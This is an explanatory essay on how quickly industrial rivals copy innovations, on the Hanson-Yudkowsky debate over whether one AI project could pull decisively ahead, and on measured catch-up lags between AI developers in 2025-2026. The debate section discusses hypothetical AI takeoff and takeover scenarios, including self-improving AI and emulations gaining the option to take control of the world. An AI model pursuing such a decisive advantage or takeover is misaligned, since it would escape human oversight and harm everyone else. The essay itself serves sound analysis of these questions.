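# How Fast Rivals Imitate Innovations, and What It Implies for AI Leads

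## How quickly rivals learned of and copied industrial innovations

When a firm develops a new product, or a better way of making an old one, it alone can use the innovation until its rivals work out what it did and copy it. Economists care how long that takes because a firm that expects instant copying has little reason to pay for research. They began to measure it around 1980, mostly by asking the people who ran industrial laboratories, and the usual answers range from several months to about three years. The economist Robin Hanson later used the fact that innovations leak to rivals to argue that no single artificial intelligence project would get far ahead of the rest.

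Leak time is how long rivals take to learn what an innovator has decided or made. Imitation lag is the time between an innovation and a rival's working copy. It can be longer than leak time, because a rival may know exactly what goes into a competitor's new alloy and still need two years to cast it. Imitation cost is what the rival spends on the copy, which economists usually express as a share of what the innovator spent.

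A spillover is knowledge that one firm pays for and another finds useful. Appropriability is how much of the profit from an innovation the innovator can keep. A firm can leak a great deal of knowledge and still do well, so spillovers do not always mean lost profit. *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, a study of why firms spend what they do on research and development (R&D), therefore models the flow of information between rivals separately from the protection of profits.

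### How soon rivals found out

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) provided the first systematic figures on leak time, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months of the decision, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Decisions leaked more slowly because they are made early, when outsiders can see little. Once development is finished, a competitor can often buy the product and study it.

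The one-year figure was fairly uniform across industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) note in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that in all but one of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed, the median respondent put the figure at six to twelve months for a new product. Their own study, usually called the Yale survey, is the largest source of evidence on the subject. They received completed questionnaires from 650 senior R&D managers in 130 lines of business (narrowly drawn industries such as petroleum refining or pumps). The managers answered many of the questions with a rating from 1, "not at all effective", to 7, "very effective".

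New processes are easier to keep secret than new products. The Yale managers rated secrecy at 4.31 as a way of protecting a new process and 3.57 for a new product. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm wants to advertise its product and get it to customers, which also lets rivals inspect it, while a process can stay inside the factory. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that American firms were more reluctant to send process technology abroad than product technology, because they thought it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally imitating a process. Among the chemical firms he asked, 72 percent of projects for entirely new products were to reach foreign markets first through the firm's own subsidiaries, compared with 17 percent for entirely new processes.

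The Yale managers ranked independent research first among the ways rivals learned about new products, with a score of 5.00. Reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) came next at 4.83, then licensing at 4.62. Hiring away the innovator's researchers, reading publications or going to technical meetings, and studying patent documents all scored close to 4. Conversations with the innovator's employees came last, at 3.64. The order for processes was similar, except that reverse engineering dropped to 4.07.

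It is surprising that independent research topped the list of ways to learn from a competitor. One manager who tried out the questionnaire offered the partial explanation that effort spent finding out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's own research in areas where it was not imitating anyone. Knowing that an innovation is possible presumably also helps a firm develop it independently.

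Conversation scored low on average, but it mattered a lot in a large group of industries. When Levin and colleagues sorted the 130 lines by how firms learned about new processes, hiring (5.1) and conversations (4.8) scored highest in a cluster of 43. American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces, show roughly how this works. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven minimill firms, and at ten of them he heard that staff routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone an acquaintance at another firm. Unless the information seemed vital to his own company, the acquaintance would help as well as he could and expect a favour back some day. Some firms trained their rivals' workers for free. Equipment suppliers noticed modifications on their visits and told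 others about them, and customers saw things on plant tours.

But minimills could keep a secret when they wanted to. One firm that was usually open kept a minor rolling technique secret for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton, because no other minimill could roll a particular shape that some customers wanted. It apparently lost the secret when its production people explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting. An average leak time therefore combines information that firms guarded with information they were willing to trade, and a well-guarded secret could last much longer than Mansfield's year.

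### How long copying took, and what it cost

Mansfield had already published a study of copying itself in 1981, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. It covered 48 new products from firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the innovation and took about 70 percent as long, according to Mansfield's summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The figures come from experience for the 34 products that had already been imitated, and from the innovating firms' estimates for the other 14.

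The ratios varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about half, the time ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. For roughly one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator to make a copy that was no better than the original. Often the innovator had a technical edge because long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents don't disclose.

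Mansfield counted imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product went on sale, so the 70 percent figure does not show how far the imitator lagged behind the innovator. That lag also depends on when the imitator starts, which leak time affects. Suppose an innovator takes four years from first research to launch, and a rival needs 70 percent of that, about 34 months. If the rival waits until it knows how the finished product works, a year after launch, its copy arrives almost four years behind. If instead the innovator decided on full development at the end of its first year, and the rival heard of the decision 15 months later and began at once, the copy arrives about 13 months behind. The lags differ by nearly three years, even though the rival copies at the same speed in both cases. The shorter lag would probably be longer in practice, since a rival that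 starts so early has no finished product to take apart.

Rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. Mansfield thought this surprisingly quick, given the common belief that a patent protects its holder from imitation until it expires. The other 40 percent had no imitator after four years, whether because nobody could copy them or because nobody found it worth the trouble.

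The Yale survey covers far more industries. Levin and colleagues asked how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market, and took the median answer in each line of business. For new products, the 129 lines divided as follows.

| Kind of new product | A year or less | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | More than 5 years | Timely copying not possible |
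|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The estimated time to copy a major unpatented product was one to three years in 89 of the 129 lines of business, and the estimate for a typical unpatented product was a year or less in 85. Processes took only slightly longer to copy, with an estimate of a year or less for a typical unpatented process in 74 lines. The difference in secrecy ratings between products and processes might suggest a larger gap.

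Copying was seldom cheap. Respondents in 98 of 127 lines of business estimated that copying a major unpatented product would cost between half and all of what the innovator had spent on R&D. For a typical unpatented product, respondents in 67 lines put the cost at half or less. Patents raised these estimates, and in 30 lines respondents expected copying a major patented product to cost more than the original R&D. In Mansfield's sample, patents raised imitation costs by a median of about 30 percent in drugs, but only 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were very expensive to copy despite weak patent protection, presumably because, as Levin and colleagues suggest, such complex products are hard to reverse engineer.

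In 73 of 129 lines of business, the median manager thought three to five firms could duplicate a major new product, and in another 27 the answer was two or fewer. For a typical new product, the most common answer was six to ten. A lag of one to three years is therefore best read as the time a handful of able competitors needed to catch up with an innovator. The rest of the industry might never have caught up by its own efforts.

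### Why a head start paid even where copying was quick

Although rivals could copy most things within three years, innovators had ways to protect their advantage and make money. The Yale managers also rated these methods, and they rated patents poorly. For new products, they gave 5.59 to sales and service efforts, 5.41 to lead time (being first) and 5.09 to moving quickly down the learning curve (cutting costs through production experience). Patents to prevent duplication got 4.33. For new processes, lead time came first, at 5.11, and patents got 3.52.

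Managers did not value lead time most in industries where copying is slow, even though a lead lasts longer there. Levin and colleagues found that most of their measures of copying time and cost were uncorrelated with the ratings for lead time and learning. Among individual respondents, the statistically significant correlations were all below 0.15, so one measure accounted for at most about 2 percent of the variation in the other. Their explanation is that lead time and learning can bring in returns even when duplication is quick and cheap.

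A firm that is alone in the market for a year sells without competition for that year, and it gains production experience and customers that an imitator starts without. Mansfield found that the innovators in his sample knew others could imitate their products for two-thirds of the cost and time, or less. They launched the products anyway, mainly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years.

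Another possible explanation is that the ratings are too noisy to correlate with anything, since random error pushes correlations towards zero. In a comment published with the Yale paper, the economist Zvi Griliches complained that a seven-point scale has no fixed reference point, so one manager's five may be another's four or six. He also showed that answers about learning curves and sales efforts hardly differed between industries.

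It probably does not account for the whole result. In Griliches's own tables, the lead-time ratings differed between industries by more than chance would produce, though by less than the ratings for product patents. The estimates of copying time also differed significantly between industries for nearly every type of innovation. Where the same respondents thought patents were effective, patented innovations took longer to duplicate. Since the questionnaire detected that link, it should also have detected a strong link between lead-time ratings and copying time if there had been one, though it could have missed a weak one.

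Griliches also made a complaint that is harder to answer. He wrote that a long lead time is good to have, but asked how a firm gets one. A high rating for lead time means that being ahead was profitable. It doesn't show how far ahead the firm was or how it got there. The rating also concerns only profit, and a firm can profit handsomely from a lead that never endangers its competitors.

### The limits of the surveys, and two later checks

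All the Yale figures are informed opinion. The researchers asked managers what was typical of their industry, partly so that no one would have to reveal company secrets, and nobody checked the answers against dated cases of copying. Although the survey drew 650 responses, only 75 of the 130 lines had more than two respondents, so the median for each of the other 55 reflects the views of one or two people. Levin and colleagues repeated most of their analysis on the 75 better-covered lines and got broadly similar results.

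The firms the survey left out matter more. It sampled publicly traded manufacturers with substantial research spending, which excluded most start-ups. Richard Gilbert, the paper's other discussant, pointed out that it also excluded firms that had already failed. If some of those firms failed because a rival got ahead and stayed ahead, the survivors' answers understate how dangerous a rival's lead could be. The survey covered only manufacturing, so it had no data on software or services.

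This evidence mostly concerns innovations that were sold. Mansfield's 48 products were all for sale, and the Yale question about copying time concerned impact on a market. A product on sale is about as exposed as a technology can be. New processes are the closest examples here of innovations that their owners use but do not sell, and even then suppliers and customers walked through the plant.

In 1994 a group at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed managers on the same subject with a better questionnaire. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, replaced the seven-point scale with a question about the percentage of innovations for which each form of protection had been effective during the previous three years. They received 1,478 responses from a sample of R&D laboratories. In most manufacturing industries, firms again emphasized patents least and lead time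 and secrecy most. Makers of computers and communications equipment named lead time as the most important form of protection.

Lead time's ranking, then, does not depend on the scale used in the Yale survey. But Cohen and colleagues found that firms in most industries relied on secrecy for new products far more than in the Yale survey. The change in the question may explain part of the difference. If firms really had become more secretive by the 1990s, though, information may have taken longer to leak from then on than Mansfield found in the 1980s.

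*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. When one firm cited another, the most common gap between the two pieces of work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's one year, but the findings need not conflict, because a citation appears long after an idea leaks. The second firm must first hear of the idea, do research that uses it and publish the result. That work may well account for most of the 3.3 years. Citations are also not evidence of copying, since firms cite work they improve on or merely mention, and a firm that quietly copies a rival's product has no reason to cite anything.

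## Hanson's argument that leaks keep any AI project's lead small

In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about machine intelligence on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, they mainly debated how likely a "hard takeoff", or foom, was, in which an AI improves itself from weak to overwhelmingly capable in a very short time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a selection of the comments. Carl Shulman contributed guest posts and mostly argued against Hanson.

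Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century. But Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he estimated that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky said that most people who rejected foom doubted that it would be fast, while Hanson doubted that it would be local, meaning that one project would pull away from everybody else. Hanson's case against a local foom relies heavily on leaks, and its main steps come from five posts.

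### What Hanson took from economics

Hanson wrote that he relied most on ideas from people who study economic growth. When Yudkowsky asked what economists knew about where discoveries come from, Hanson pointed him to the fields of economic growth and research policy, and especially to Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth". In such theories, as Yudkowsky summarized them after some reading, people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine N ideas three at a time, there are N!/(3!(N−3)!) combinations, or 161,700 for a hundred ideas. Nobody could explore them all, so progress depends on the number of people exploring. Yudkowsky complained that the data tested only the claim that ideas outnumber the people available to exploit them, and did not support the account of where ideas come from.

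Growth theory of this sort concerns a whole economy, so it doesn't show how long one firm can keep a discovery from its rivals, which is what Mansfield and the Yale researchers tried to measure. None of the five posts cites Mansfield or the Yale survey, and none contains a measured lag. Hanson argued from leakiness in general, and the one duration he offered was his own judgement.

### Step 1: Each great transition displaced outsiders less than the one before

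Hanson began with history in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. He counted perhaps four times when growth had switched to a much faster rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Those who started each new kind of growth gained from it, but their gains relative to everyone else seemed to shrink each time. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe.

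Hanson suggested three causes. First, better information sharing lets people adopt an insight that would otherwise spread only as its holders displaced them. Second, groups have become more interdependent, and trading partners tend to rise together. Third, fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a first mover whose advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time has fewer generations in which to use it. Hanson admitted that this third cause was sensitive to changes in generation times. AI would probably weaken it, since people can copy a program in minutes and he expected the next economy to take a week to a month to double. He regarded the other two as fairly robust trends and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality.

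Four events are a small sample, and Yudkowsky thought Hanson misread them. In "Surprised by Brains" he took the rise of humans as the better model for AI, because humans far surpassed chimpanzees after only a few million years of separate evolution. Hanson answered that chimpanzees could not copy a genetic improvement in human brains, whereas humans imitate one another all the time. He asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would be improving its own mind, and a human cannot install a better cortical algorithm. Other AIs perhaps could, however, and Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach them.

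A reader of the June post had already proposed a more ordinary barrier. The reader wrote that farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse engineer, but an AI's owner can keep the code on a server where nobody else can take it apart. This fits the survey evidence, since the Yale managers also found secrecy more effective for processes than for products. Such secrecy is a reason to expect slower leaks, though people can still talk or change jobs.

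### Step 2: Leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between best and second best

In "Friendliness Factors" Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed fifteen things that affect how much better the best one will be than the others. Leaks reduce the differences, because competitors who learn about each other's efforts copy the best of them. Shared standards help competitors understand and use what leaks. Differences grow if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later wins easier. With more competitors, the second-best firm is closer to the best, but the average firm is further behind. Hanson attributed the modest differences among farmers and among industrialists mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought this was a good sign for the future.

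Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. He cared most about "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further work or changes how the competitor itself is built. An AI that improves its own design is better at making the next improvement, whereas a better lawnmower doesn't help its maker design the next one. A small lead in AI can therefore grow before anyone copies it. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on past success any more than human teams with tools do.

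Yudkowsky attacked the assumption of sharing more directly in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He argued that AI projects differed so much in design that what one program had learned was useless to another. People writing a new AI program in 2008 might start from a standard set of examples, but their program did its own learning because they did not buy ready-made knowledge. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble exchanging what each had separately learned about an apple. He thought improvements to a program's code would also be hard to share, so the benefits of self-improvement would stay with the AI that made them. He allowed that AIs able to do AI research could trade improvements, but he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

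This objection depends on AI developers using different designs, as they did in 2008. If they came to build on similar designs, Hanson's point about shared standards would apply to them. The objection also mostly concerns what programs can pass to each other. A rival laboratory may only need to hear the main idea from someone who knows it, and Yudkowsky conceded that abstract insights would be easier to trade than code.

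His fallback argument was that even if AIs shared everything among themselves, biological humans could adopt none of it, and would be like a country in which nobody can invest. That would be a disaster for humans, but it does not count against Hanson's claim that any one project's lead would be small, since many AIs would leave humans behind together.

### Step 3: Useful tools need thousands of small insights

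Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

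Engelbart's team had a head start in a powerful and self-improving technology, but it did not go far. In "Friendly Teams" Hanson recounted that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped it much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project that works in isolation misses most of them.

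Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission causes, and used it for the further improvements each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the process dies out. Suppose a program makes itself 20 percent faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The total gain goes from 20 percent to 24, then to 24.8, and never passes 25. Engelbart's tools made typing and editing easier, but people still did the hard thinking, so k was far below 1. Most progress in computing also came from outside his laboratory. If a team makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent gain in its own productivity increases that progress by only half a percent.

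Both explanations predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure isn't evidence for one over the other. They make different predictions about a project that could do nearly all of its own research by machine. On Yudkowsky's account, such a project might succeed where Engelbart failed, because its improvements would feed back into almost everything it depended on. Hanson expected it to fall behind. In "Dreams of Autarky" he wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but stay far behind small groups that trade with everyone else, which also improve. He also guessed that a few insights help with a very wide range of problems, while most help with only a few problems. If one of the widely useful insights mattered enough in AI, a single team could gain more from it than Engelbart gained from the mouse.

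### Step 4: A leading brain-emulation project would be hardly more than a year ahead

Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and talk. In "Emulations Go Foom" he supposed that dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid. When one succeeded, the news would bring enormous investment into the race.

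A rival that had chosen a different method would have to retool before copying the leader. Hanson couldn't imagine very many methods of emulating a brain, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would still have to make its emulations cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. It would start selling them once they cost well below the wages of some profession, because the revenue would be irresistible even though selling risked more leaks. The first project to produce an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make them really cheap.

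Hanson's guess of a year is close to Mansfield's figure for how long the details of a new product stayed secret, but Mansfield's rivals were learning about a finished product, while Hanson was estimating the gap between competing projects. Hanson's guess also assumes there are few methods. For hand-coded AI, where Yudkowsky saw a great variety of designs, Hanson's own reasoning would allow a longer lead.

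Shulman replied that organizations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces have kept them much longer when their people believed in the cause. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it was more successful at keeping them from Nazi Germany. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets are never kept. That claim makes a lead as large as the one humans have over chimpanzees unlikely, but it is fully consistent with a lead of several months or a few years.

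Shulman's other objection was that an emulation project could copy its workers. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" he let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the amount of computer hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

A project with ten times the hardware learns ten times as fast at every stage. A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms, and the project would replace thousands of human engineers with millions of emulated ones while rivals were still hiring people. The equation alone doesn't support Shulman's conclusion that enough hardware would set off an explosion of progress. With h fixed, more hardware only speeds up the same course of events. Whether progress accelerates or peters out along that course depends on how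 quickly e rises with s, which Shulman did not estimate.

Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. He said that a lead in making emulations brings in money, but anyone with money can pay for research. He added that the leader's own emulations aren't cheap, because it gives up the rent that others would have paid for each one it keeps. Shulman answered that as long as only one project knew how to make cost-effective emulations, its research spending would go much further than anyone else's, and that selling the technology would give up this advantage. Hanson's reply works well once emulations are on the market, but Shulman's position seems stronger before then, when rivals can't buy emulations however much money they have.

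Copying might also prevent leaks. Copies of one loyal engineer would begin with the same aims, and Shulman suggested that their owners could preserve those aims by regularly restoring saved versions. Hanson was sceptical, writing that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and a firm seeking profit would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power. Shulman doubted that any government that understood the stakes would leave the matter to such a firm. He asked Hanson how likely a secret state project with a six-month lead would be to take control of the world. Hanson gave no number and said that Shulman would have to defend his model of how such a regime arises.

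### Step 5: Foom needs growth faster than rivals can react

In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's position and said he found the growth rate hardest to believe. In this scenario, an AI would go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, perhaps doubling its abilities in an hour. Hanson wrote that the key issues came from this timescale being so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". If the leader needs only a week, a rival months behind would be too late even if it knew everything about the leader's design. Hanson's argument from leaks therefore works only if growth is slow enough for rivals to use what they learn.

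In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky had described a one-day lead. He imagined a world that already had molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom and supply extremely fast computers. Many countries are racing to emulate brains, and one gets emulated researchers working a day before the others. The researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so in the first hour they do more than a year of work on their own design. That work raises their speed to a hundred thousand times human speed, and after another hour, in which they do eleven more years of work, they reach a million times. If they could keep that up for the rest of the day, they would have done some 2,500 years of research by the time the next country had its first emulated researchers.

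Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in this future. He meant it to show that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their manufacturing and research in-house. The scenario also depends on the fast computers existing before the emulations do. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give no advantage.

Hanson doubted that manufacturing would become so self-contained, but in "Total Tech Wars" he conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages. He denied that the group would have to use that wealth for conquest, unless people had persuaded themselves to treat the technology as a total war. This defence concerns what the leader would choose to do and does not rely on leaks.

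In the comments on that post Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape.

| Landscape | If developers keep their progress to themselves | If developers share it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | One pulls ahead and dominates the rest | The leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate |
| With cliffs, or with progress that is hard to share | One gains the option of taking over | One may still gain that option, through a single further discovery |

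Leaks are a kind of involuntary sharing, so they would change the outcome only in the somewhat steep landscape. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and placed AI among the cliffs. Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to treat it that way. He said Yudkowsky would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than anything humans had seen before, and that he had not yet heard one.

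Yudkowsky tried to supply it over the next few days. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", he argued that all past growth came from human brains that hardly changed while knowledge built up around them. An AI that redesigned its own thinking could use each improvement to make the next. He thought its progress would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because a steady pace that humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

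In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson compared this to a start-up's forecast that sales will stay flat for a while and then shoot upwards. He pointed out that economists already knew of many cases where one kind of growth makes another easier. A larger population has more inventors, for example, and cheaper transport allows larger factories. Few such cases had led to long stretches of accelerating growth. Neither man had any observations of an AI doing AI research with which to test the other's reasoning. Hanson thought another sudden jump in growth was possible, since history contained three. He expected it to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those that farmers and industrialists had faced.

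## How AI developers catch up with one another, and how long it takes

In 2008 Hanson could only guess how far ahead a leading project would be. Companies have since released hundreds of large language models, the kind of AI that answers questions and writes code, and outsiders have tested many of them, so the gaps can now be measured. The usual measure is the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to match a leader's earlier performance, by copying or by its own discovery. Most recent averages are between three and ten months, shorter than the one to three years the Yale managers usually gave for copying a major unpatented product. The comparison is loose because an AI developer catches up as soon as its model is equally good, even if it works differently.

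### What passes to a follower

A published paper can give a follower the whole idea behind a method, but the follower still has to gather the data, write the code and find out which settings work at large scale. Major developers have also kept cutting what they disclose about training data and model size, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's survey of the field. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades such disclosure, fell from 58 to 40.

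Researchers who change employers bring unpublished knowledge, including which expensive experiments failed, but they leave behind the trained model, the data and the computers. In mid-2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Its next flagship model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it scored just below a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months earlier. Meta also spent heavily on computers, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

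Anyone may download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a follower gets the finished product and can train it further. It doesn't get the data or the know-how to make the next model unless the developer publishes those too. Open release helps developers whose own models are worse. According to Epoch AI, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. A follower can therefore download a model close to the frontier but not the best one. An analyst told DW that open release also benefits Chinese laboratories by letting them enlist people around the world to test and improve their models.

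A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and customers see only its answers. Rivals can learn what it does well, how fast it is and what it costs, but they can't take it apart as they could a pump. Like a factory process, it is easier to keep secret than a physical product.

Distillation partly overcomes this. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the same abilities. Developers also distill their own models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that it had trained further on the outputs of its own, much larger R1. However, the answers don't reveal how the leader trained its model, and the follower needs a capable model of its own to start with. The leader can also block customers it suspects of distillation.

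Sometimes a follower needs little more than the news that something works. It can then fund a line of research that had looked like a gamble.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It also said the model did better with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the details of the method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

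DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with open weights and a paper explaining the method, which was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave its existing model V3 mathematics and programming problems that a computer could mark, and rewarded correct answers. A first version trained only this way learned to reason at length, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model on some worked examples before the reinforcement learning.

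OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately. Since OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. DeepSeek therefore seems to have worked out mostly on its own how to build R1, while knowing roughly what OpenAI had done.

DeepSeek took a little over four months to catch up with OpenAI, counting from o1-preview to R1, but other ways of counting give very different answers. DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, and reported 79.8 percent for R1 on a mathematics competition against 79.2 for o1. On that test the lag was five weeks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, DeepSeek came within a point of o1 only with an updated R1 on 28 May 2025, nearly six months after o1's full launch.

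### How to measure a catch-up lag

The basic method is to take a score that the leader reached, find the date on which a follower reached it, and count the time between the two. Repeating this for several scores gives an average lag. Epoch AI instead starts with the follower. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch AI averages these lags over the period. The daily lag therefore grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model is released.

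A difference of 0.06 points in Epoch score, far smaller than the margin of error, can change the measured lag by more than three months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had scored 150.00. If the follower has to equal the leader's score, GLM-5.1 had not yet matched GPT-5 and was eight months behind. But when Epoch AI compares China with the United States, it treats scores within one point as equal. By that rule GLM-5.1 had matched GPT-5, so the lag is measured from the first clearly better model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, and falls to about four and a half months.

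The length of the lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, outscored it in January 2026, nine months after the release but thirteen after the announcement.

The measured lag depends on the choice of benchmark too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. If so, the longer lag is the better guide to how useful the models are for new work.

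Saturated benchmarks, which the best models have nearly solved, can completely hide a follower's lag. Suppose a leader scores 98 out of 100 in January and 98 again in July with a much stronger model, because the last two questions have faulty answer keys. A follower that scores 98 in July appears to have caught up, although it may only have matched the leader's January model.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

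Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. Requiring a strictly higher score on the actual data would have raised the average to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap may have grown slightly. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

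More recent estimates cover narrower skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months for a September test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

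Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis after only 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

Epoch AI found that Chinese developers lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model outscored until May 2024. The average lag for open models over nearly the same years was shorter, at three months, partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models.

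In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that Chinese AI models were about eight months behind. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that only the government could run some of its tests, and would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion. The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but independent analysts also find longer lags on private tests.

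Caixin Global (2026) reported that, according to the 2026 AI Index, the best American and Chinese models differed in performance by only 2.7 percent, which seems to conflict with all of these figures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so the same difference in score can reflect a large or small difference in ability. That makes 2.7 percent hard to interpret. A lag in months depends only on which model is better and when each came out, so stretching the scale doesn't change it.

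The leading American laboratories are closer to each other. The table shows when each company first reached three levels on Epoch AI's scores, and how long after the first company it did so.

| Level | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.00) | First, August 2025 | 3.4 months | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 0.8 months | First, November 2025 | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |
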